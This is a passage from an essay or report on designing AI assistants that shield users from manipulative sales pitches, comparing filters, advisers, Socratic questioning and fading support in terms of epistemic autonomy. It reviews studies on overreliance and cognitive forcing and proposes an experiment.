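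The standard example is a trial, where courts keep hearsay and a defendant's earlier convictions from jurors, who would probably give them too much weight. Jurors have no say in this, but court rules are public, and lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge excluded and can appeal. A filter that its provider turns on by default and never explains has none of these safeguards. A juror's mistake also affects the defendant, whereas Maria is risking her own savings.

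Even if some interference is justified, not everyone is entitled to interfere. The philosopher Croce argues that this entitlement depends on the interferer's virtues, whether the interferer is an individual, a group or an institution. A company would have trouble meeting this standard if it earned more whenever users felt endangered, or if it sold funds that competed with the ones it blocked.

A filter may protect Maria's savings without serving her epistemic good. If it hides the true statement that the Larkfield Fund returned 9 percent, she may be safer, but she knows less. This is ordinary paternalism, and its defender has to justify it by her welfare.

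### The argument that filters increase autonomy

Defenders of filters can turn the appeal to autonomy around:

1. Manipulation changes beliefs by getting around a person's reasoning.
2. When someone else changes a person's beliefs in that way, the person does not control them.
3. A filter can remove manipulation before it works.
4. So a filter can increase its user's autonomy.

Lara's (2021) account of autonomy in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* supports this. People are autonomous when they govern their own actions instead of following an external will. To do so, they need to endorse their values after some reflection and have the resolve and self-control to act on them. Maria might endorse her plan to compare three funds and still lack the resolve at midnight. Pressure can also weaken her confidence. Zagzebski writes that "attacks on self-trust are attacks on autonomy,"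 and a seller who keeps reminding Maria how bad she is with money is attacking her self-trust, as is an assistant that keeps telling her she can't handle her own messages.

The main difficulty with filtering is that someone has to decide what counts as manipulation. A doctor's accurate warning may frighten a patient, and a charity's photograph of a hungry child may be both moving and true. Whoever decides what counts for millions of users has a great deal of power over what they hear.

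A silent filter may even count as manipulation. Lara cites philosophers who hold that influence is manipulative if it exploits the non-rational parts of someone's psychology or works in a way that isn't obvious to them. Hiding messages without people's knowledge meets the second description. Lara also warns of "hypernudging", in which software learns from people's past behavior and keeps rearranging their options to make some more appealing. A filter that learned which messages left Maria calm and which upset her could end up doing this.

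Narrower rules reduce the problem. An assistant could use a phone call or a database to block messages that state a closing date the fund's managers deny, without needing a theory of manipulation. Maria could also write the rule herself, for example one that blocks any seller who doesn't state the commission. Rules like these would miss a chatbot that praised risk-taking for months, and that kind of influence is the most likely to change what she values.

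The argument also doesn't show that the message has to be removed. If telling Maria that the deadline is false frees her from the pressure, she can still see the fund's true return and the adviser's own words. A filter protects her autonomy better than a warning only if she would give in despite it. That does happen, since manipulative agents sometimes succeeded even when people had a warden.

### A Socratic assistant for moral decisions

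Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, consider a similar choice of designs for AI that would help people make better moral decisions. In the design they call exhaustive, a machine decides and people obey. One of their objections is that this would stop moral progress. A machine built on widespread nineteenth-century views of slavery would have kept enforcing them, and nobody would have argued against them.

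In the auxiliary design, people supply their values and the machine works out what to do, much like a filter they have configured. Lara and Deckers think this leaves people too passive, because they need not understand how the machine got from their values to its advice. If it stopped working, their decisions might be hardly better than before. They would also have little reason to reconsider their values, since advice from a reliable machine would seem to confirm them.

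In the Socratic design, the user proposes an answer first and makes the final decision. The assistant checks the answer for unsupported facts, unclear concepts and faulty logic, and describes what the main ethical theories imply. It also monitors the user's body and surroundings, and could warn someone short of sleep, such as Maria at midnight, that this is a bad time to decide. Lara and Deckers conclude that such an assistant would increase autonomy, because people would reach their decisions by their own reasoning.

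Whoever chooses a Socratic assistant's questions also steers the user. Some of Lara and Deckers' sample questions are open, such as "What makes you think that?" Others contain a verdict, such as "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" Asking "Do you know that this is not a common value?" pushes people toward the majority view.

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) favor the Socratic design but agree that a question can be a disguised instruction, such as "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" They distinguish learning by deference, as when a friend tells you that it is raining, from learning by inspiration, as when the friend points to the window. An assistant can inspire with a plain statement if the user treats it as something to think about, and it can act as an authority by asking a question. The attitude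 the design encourages is what matters. This usefully corrects the idea that withholding verdicts is enough to protect autonomy.

The assistant's persuasive power makes the objection more serious. Lara and Deckers expect their assistant to influence people more than a human adviser would, partly because users will feel the decision is entirely their own. They count this as an advantage, and suggest that an assistant whose manner matches the user's personality and emotional state would win more trust, but a dishonest provider would want the same features. Lara later rejected the emotional matching because it could make users dependent or help a malicious designer manipulate them. Lara's later version has no human or animal form, and users can stop at any point to ask where a piece of information comes from.

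Lara's main defense against steering is neutrality: the assistant would hold no moral position and would demand only that people be consistent, clear and faithful to the facts. These demands rule out some steering, but they still let the assistant choose the topics. It could ask ten questions about the Larkfield Fund's fees and none about its returns without breaking any rule of logic. Lara also sees no problem if the assistant learns to play along with a user's unclear concept until the argument fails, instead of pointing out the mistake. Good teachers do this, but the user doesn't know where the conversation is heading.

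Questions are harder to abuse when the user supplies the content. In *The Maieutic Machine*, Rossi suggests that an AI could ask people to state an objection to their own position, or to say what they would decide if one relevant fact changed. The user has to think of the objection, so the assistant's designer has less control over what it is.

These proposals include no experiments. They also concern morality, where the reasoning matters for its own sake. Landes and colleagues argue that people who do the right thing only because a machine told them to are no better as moral agents. Maria mainly wants to keep her savings, and she would probably accept a correct answer she didn't work out herself. The case for Socratic questions is therefore stronger when a chatbot is trying to change her politics than when it is trying to sell her a fund.

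### Four hard cases

| Case | Self-reliance | Self-government | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible rewriting | Only apparent | None | None |
| Filter that shows what it removed | Reduced, but she can look | Kept, if she checks | Mostly kept |
| Filter chosen in advance for moments of weakness | Suspended for a time | Kept, and perhaps strengthened | Depends on who can unlock it |
| Person with dementia | Shrinks as the illness advances | Rests largely on earlier choices | At risk from scammers and from whoever runs the filter |

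Invisible rewriting preserves epistemic autonomy least. Maria may reason well about the calm sentences she reads, but she wrongly believes the adviser wrote them. She can't decide whether to rely on a rewriter she doesn't know about, and its provider could make anyone appear to say anything. An epistemic paternalist might reply that she ends up with a more accurate view of the fund, but she could get the same benefit from a rewrite with a label and a link to the original.

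A filter could show Maria a list of the messages it blocked, with the sender, the original text and the reason for each block. She could then test the filter by reading 20 of them, picked at random. If none are honest, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of the blocked messages are honest (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). That limit is loose, but many users or an independent auditor could pool their samples to tighten it. The list would also contain evidence if the provider quietly blocked its competitors. Reading the list does expose her to the manipulation again, so she might do better to check it when she is not under pressure.

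The filter for moments of weakness resembles Ulysses' order that his sailors tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens. At noon, Maria sets it to hold every investment pitch that arrives after ten at night, and locks the setting until morning. At midnight she may want to turn it off. On Lara's account, the filter serves her autonomy if her noon decision reflects values she has thought about and at midnight she lacks the resolve to act on them.

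But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a filter can hold them to an old preference. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (2025) discusses the related danger that personalized AI advisers may hijack users' values. It proposes "co-reasoning," a dialogue that involves users in the decisions and shows them gaps between their stated values, the values they aspire to and their behavior. Maria's assistant could ask her every few months, during the day, whether she still wants the rule. She also remains free of domination only if the lock expires by itself. If a spouse or the provider controls when it opens, she has given someone else power over what she reads.

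The balance between boosting and filtering changes as dementia progresses. Early on, questions and warnings may still help the person decide. Later, the person may forget a warning before the caller has finished talking. Choices they made while well are then the best evidence of how they wanted to be protected, but their present wishes still count. Someone who can no longer compare two investment funds may still know that they enjoy talking to a particular friend.

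The filter also gives power to whoever runs it. A relative who controls it could block a lawyer, a neighbor or another child along with the scammers. If the person asks the family to turn it off, a reasonable compromise would be to stop filtering conversations but keep the hold on large payments, and to send a bank or someone outside the family a record of what the filter blocks. This would give less protection against callers who ask for small sums.

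### The best design under each notion

A Socratic assistant that asks open questions best preserves Maria's self-reliance while she is dealing with a message, and prebunking does so when no assistant is running. An adviser ranks lower because it does the detecting for her, though she still weighs the result. A filter ranks last, even if it is transparent.

No single design best preserves self-government. Maria could choose a warden, a Socratic assistant or a filter that shows what it removed, and govern herself equally well with each, provided she has evidence of how it performs and can stop using it. Only silent filtering is incompatible with self-government. Some training also helps, because she has to know when her judgment is weak to decide when to rely on the assistant instead.

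Under non-domination, the best choice depends on whether Maria has more reason to fear the provider or a persuader. Prebunking protects her best against the provider, because nothing stays between her and her messages once the lesson ends, and because boosts rely less on a benevolent designer. Against a persuader she can't resist, a filter that shows what it removed protects her better, especially if its provider sells her nothing else.

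Self-government seems the right standard for decisions about money, because most people care more about getting a good result than about working it out themselves. Self-reliance deserves more weight in politics and morality, where Baril's objection applies and where nobody can settle disputes about manipulation by checking a fact such as a closing date. Non-domination matters in both kinds of decision, because people who can't detect a change in the filter can't judge whether it still deserves their trust.

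## Assistants that explain themselves and withdraw support over time

Maria could use one assistant that blocks the most dangerous messages, explains the milder ones, and leaves more of the judging to her as she improves. Research on teaching offers a model for such an assistant, along with some warnings.

### Help that is meant to end

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the word "scaffolding" for temporary help of this kind in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*. In their study, a tutor taught children aged three to five to build a pyramid from interlocking blocks. According to *Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise*, the tutor let children set the pace as far as possible, and otherwise simplified the task, kept them working and pointed out the features that mattered.

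Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces the word "fading" to a 1989 work by Collins, Brown and Newman, in which a master gives less help as an apprentice grasps a skill. Pea argues that help that never fades is "distributed intelligence" rather than scaffolding, because a person and a tool accomplish something together. Pea also argues that for some tasks fading makes no sense, because nobody could do them without the tool.

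By this definition, a warden that stays on permanently is distributed intelligence, and parts of Maria's assistant should remain on too. She can learn to ask who earns a commission, but the assistant should keep comparing closing dates with a database because she can't learn to check every one in a second.

The usual rule for fading is to give more help after a failure and less after a success. The main evidence for it was a 1978 experiment by Wood and others, in which children taught by this rule did far better than children taught by three other methods. The experiment had 32 children, eight for each method. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated it with 285 three-year-olds. Their tutors followed the methods about as closely as the original tutors had, but children taught by the rule did no better afterward on their own than children in the other groups.

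In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit blames the simplicity of the rule and says that timing and dosing matter, but doesn't conclude that scaffolding never works. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, quotes Wood's own later doubts about whether anyone can know in advance how long to let a learner struggle. The result comes from three-year-olds working with blocks, who are very different from adults managing savings, but it means that any fading rule for Maria is a guess until someone tests it.

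### A procedure for Maria

A fading assistant for Maria could work like this:

1. It holds back only messages that could do severe harm, such as a request to move more than $2,000 that rests on a claim the assistant can show is false. It tells her that it has held a message and lets her read it the next day.
2. It lets milder manipulation through with an explanation.
3. As she improves, it asks for her judgment before showing its own. It also asks about some honest messages, so that the question doesn't give the answer away.
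4. It adds harmless practice messages, half of them manipulative and half honest, and tells her the answer after she has judged each one.
5. It measures how well she judges the practice messages without help.
6. It reduces help when she does well and restores it when she does badly.

The Larkfield pitch is for all $40,000 and includes a false deadline, so the assistant would hold it no matter how skilled Maria had become. By the next day the deadline would have passed, and she could read the pitch as a lesson.

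For milder messages, the assistant would have three levels of help. At the full level, Maria sees an explanation beside the message. At the shared level, she answers a question first and then sees the explanation. At the light level, she gets no help until she has decided, and then learns whether she was right.

The shared level could borrow a method from *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), in which Hou, Lee and colleagues built a programming tutor that fades its help within a single conversation. The tutor names a decision the learner has to make and points to where the answer can be found. If the learner doesn't use this help, the tutor adds a specific hint, and then a similar but simpler case. After three failed attempts, it gives the answer to that decision. As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest kind for the next decision.

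Suppose a budgeting app displays a countdown showing that its half-price subscription offer ends in ten minutes. The assistant could ask Maria, who uses the app, how she might check this and mention the app's price page. Next it could suggest that she reload the page and watch the countdown. Then it could describe a shop that has held a closing-down sale for three years. If none of this helped, it would tell her that the countdown restarts for every visitor.

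The table shows Maria's results over six months. All the numbers are invented. Each month she judges 20 practice messages alone, 10 manipulative and 10 honest. Help drops one level if she rejects at least 8 of the manipulative messages and accepts at least 8 of the honest ones. It rises one level if she gets fewer than 6 of either kind right, and otherwise stays the same.

| Month | Level of help | Manipulative messages rejected | Honest messages accepted | Next month |
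|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Full |
| 2 | Full | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Full |
| 3 | Full | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Shared |
| 4 | Shared | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Light |
| 5 | Light | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Shared |
| 6 | Shared | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Light |

The assistant has to count Maria's judgments of honest messages, as well as manipulative ones, when it decides how much to help her. By month 2 she had become suspicious of nearly everything, so a rule that counted only the manipulation she rejected would have reduced her help. In month 5 she did badly with little help, so the assistant restored some of it.

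With only ten messages, luck would often decide the result. Someone who really catches 60 percent of manipulative messages would catch at least 8 of 10 in about one month in six, and would have about a two-thirds chance of doing so at least once in six months. Someone who really catches 80 percent would catch fewer than 8 in about a third of months. Requiring 16 out of 20 over two months would cut the first person's chance of passing to about 5 percent, but it would also slow fading for people who were ready.

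### What fading costs while she learns

Less help means more mistakes at first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Maria receives eight mildly manipulative pitches a month and loses $25 each time she falls for one. She falls for two with full explanations and four with less help, so fading costs her an extra $50 a month.

Practice helps her when a persuader reaches her without the assistant. Suppose she has a 3 percent chance each year of getting a telephone pitch for her whole $40,000, and that practice cuts her chance of falling for it from 60 to 40 percent. That saves her 0.03 × 0.20 × $40,000, or $240 a year on average. Fading would then pay for itself if the extra losses lasted less than about five months for each year the skill lasted. If the skill lasted only six months, the extra losses would have to end within about two and a half months.

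Fading comes out ahead in these calculations only because the assistant still holds back the severe messages. If it let through a $40,000 pitch, and she were 25 percentage points more likely to fall for it than with help, that one message would cost her $10,000 on average.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations don't automatically reduce overreliance, meaning agreement with an AI when it is wrong, and several earlier experiments found no reduction. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. In its five studies, 731 participants tried to pick the true exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time.

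The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, people who saw the path overrelied about as much as people who saw only the suggested exit. On the largest mazes, which were laborious to solve alone, the path reduced overreliance. Highlighted paths also worked better than written directions such as "left, up, right", which took more effort to follow. People overrelied less when they earned more for correct answers.

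For Maria, a paragraph on the psychology of scarcity is like the written directions. A link to the fund managers' page, with the closing date marked, is more like the highlighted path, and it would let her catch the assistant's mistakes as well as the seller's. But some manipulation, such as months of praise for risk-taking, can't be exposed by pointing to a single fact she could check.

Explanations that leave people to finish the reasoning seem to protect them less from overreliance on AI than full explanations do. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full ones reduced it more. The abstract reports no later test without the AI, which would be needed to show whether partial explanations are worthwhile.

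### Asking for a judgment first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping one ingredient. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

| When the AI was wrong | Followed it to the wrong ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
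|---|---|---|
| Suggestion with an explanation | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with forcing did better than people with ordinary suggestions, but people without AI did best. Across all the questions, people with forcing did about as well as people with ordinary suggestions. Results did not differ reliably among the three forcing designs, one of which had people answer before they saw the suggestion.

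The gain was also uneven. On the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats this trait as especially relevant when an AI adapts its help to the person. Withdrawing support on the same schedule for everyone could repeat the problem of lessons that most help the people who need them least.

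Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who found no detectable benefit from their own required replies, describe another experiment, with 373 people, on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The results may differ because anyone can look at a plate and spot the bread, whereas a person with no basis for an opinion gains little from having to state one. If so, asking Maria to judge a fund before she knows anything about commissions would be useless, and she would need the full level first.

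### Warnings lose force

People stop noticing warnings they see often. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that changing a warning's appearance slows this down. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people were much more likely to disregard warnings that interrupted another task than the same warnings shown at a quieter moment. Maria's assistant could therefore wait to show a note until she has finished typing or is about to send money.

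Fading may help here even if it teaches nothing. An assistant that stays quiet about the tricks Maria now handles shows her fewer notes, so she has less chance to get used to them. But she could also come to read silence as approval, so the assistant should display its current level of help.

### Tests after the help ends

Most studies of adaptive help don't test how people perform without it. Hou and colleagues had 131 adults complete three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered whatever it was asked, one only asked questions, and one adjusted its help as described above. The adjusting tutor frustrated people less than the question-only tutor and gave away the complete answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six. The experiment shows people will tolerate such a tutor, but it had no test afterward, so it can't show that they learned more.

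Hou and colleagues also found that learners often didn't answer the tutor's questions, so it had to guess whether to fade its support. Fading tended to last when the learner's message at least addressed the decision in question. Maria's assistant has the same problem when she ignores a pitch, because she may have seen through it or just been busy. The assistant should count only messages she has judged.

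*LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace coaching system that restricts what learners can request once they start an independent attempt at a task. Its designers present this as a coarse withdrawal point and do not claim that it is a tested method of gradually fading support.

The best recent evidence comes from a design that keeps help available. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practiced fractions, most of them with an AI that offered guidance and gave full solutions only on request. Between exercises, some people saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a full solution. On a later test without AI, it raised the odds of a correct answer by about 50 percent, enough to take someone who would otherwise get 60 percent right to about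 69 percent.

The researchers also tried rewarding people with points for doing more themselves. A correct answer earned 10 points with no help or only general guidance, 5 with an intermediate result and 1 with the full solution. The points did not change how often people asked for solutions or how they did on the test.

*Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) calls the difficulty of judging when to withdraw help the "fading problem" and suggests focusing on how students regulate their own use of AI. Maier and colleagues' result supports that idea. Maria's assistant could tell her each month how often she opened its verdict before forming her own, such as on 14 of 20 messages, and let her decide what to change. But Maier and colleagues studied fractions, which have right answers and no opponent, and their test didn't measure whether the gain lasted for weeks.

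Another way to partly withdraw help is to raise its price. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people improved from the first round to the last by 1.95 correct answers a minute if they never had hints, 1.66 if hints were expensive and 1.32 if hints were cheap. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the difference between no hints and cheap hints could be due to chance.

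### Difficulties with the procedure

Practice messages can annoy people, which may be why the hospital staff closed their phishing lessons within seconds. If the assistant labels the messages, Maria will be on her guard and her scores will be too high, but if it doesn't, the company that protects her will also be deceiving her with fake scams.

Asking for Maria's consent first removes much of the objection. The assistant could send only a few practice messages a week, reveal each one as soon as she responds, and never imitate a fraud alert or a relative in trouble. But if she knows some messages are tests, she may mistake a real scam for one and play along. She should therefore be able to ask whether any message is practice and get an immediate, truthful answer.

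Skills also fade. Phishing training appears to wear off within months, so the assistant would have to keep testing Maria after withdrawing most of its help. A few test messages a month might be enough to notice a decline, and they would also give her some practice. Some people won't improve, and others, such as people with advancing dementia, will get worse. Permanent help makes sense for them, and the assistant should stop testing them once it is clear they need it.

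The provider's interests are harder to manage. A company that charges a monthly fee could set the passing score too high or make the practice messages too hard for anyone to pass, so that customers conclude they still need the product. A company that pays for the computing power used in each explanation has an incentive to withdraw help too early and present this as teaching.

An outside body could write the practice messages and publish how each provider's customers score without help. A bank or an insurer that covers fraud losses might be a better provider because it gains when its customers judge well, though it may also have funds to sell them.

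### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here compares how well a filter, an adviser, a Socratic assistant and an assistant that withdraws support over time protect people from manipulative persuaders, and then tests all the participants without help. Such an experiment would need six groups.

| Group | What people get for eight weeks | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Conversations only | Shows what people learn by themselves |
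| Filter | Manipulative messages blocked, with a list of what it blocked | Tests whether skills decline without practice |
| Adviser | An explained warning beside each suspicious message | Tests whether explanations teach |
| Socratic assistant | Questions, with feedback afterward | Tests whether answering questions teaches |
| Fading assistant | The six-step procedure | Tests the combination |
| Adviser with practice | Full explanations throughout, plus the fading group's practice messages | Separates the effect of fading from that of practice |

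Every group would talk to honest advisers as well as manipulative ones, built on several models with different tactics. Researchers would give participants money that the persuaders could win from them, so that mistakes cost something but nobody lost their own savings. They would score both how much money participants lost and how many honest offers they refused.

The tests without help would take place one day, one month and six months after the eight weeks end. They would use new persuaders, including some on the telephone. A test on the last day, with the assistant still on, would show how much protection each design gave during the eight weeks.

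The later tests should measure the transfer effect that Trattner defined, using the group that had no assistant as the comparison. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the "skilling effect", in which a negative value suggests deskilling.

The experiment would need to recruit about 2,150 people so that 250 remained in each group after 30 percent dropped out over six months. Groups of that size would be large enough to detect a 5-point difference if scores varied as they did in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study. The experiment would need more people if the researchers corrected for making many comparisons.

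The comparison between the last two groups would matter most for evaluating the procedure. If the fading group later did no better than people who had the same practice but kept their explanations throughout, withdrawing help would have exposed the fading group to manipulation without teaching them anything extra.
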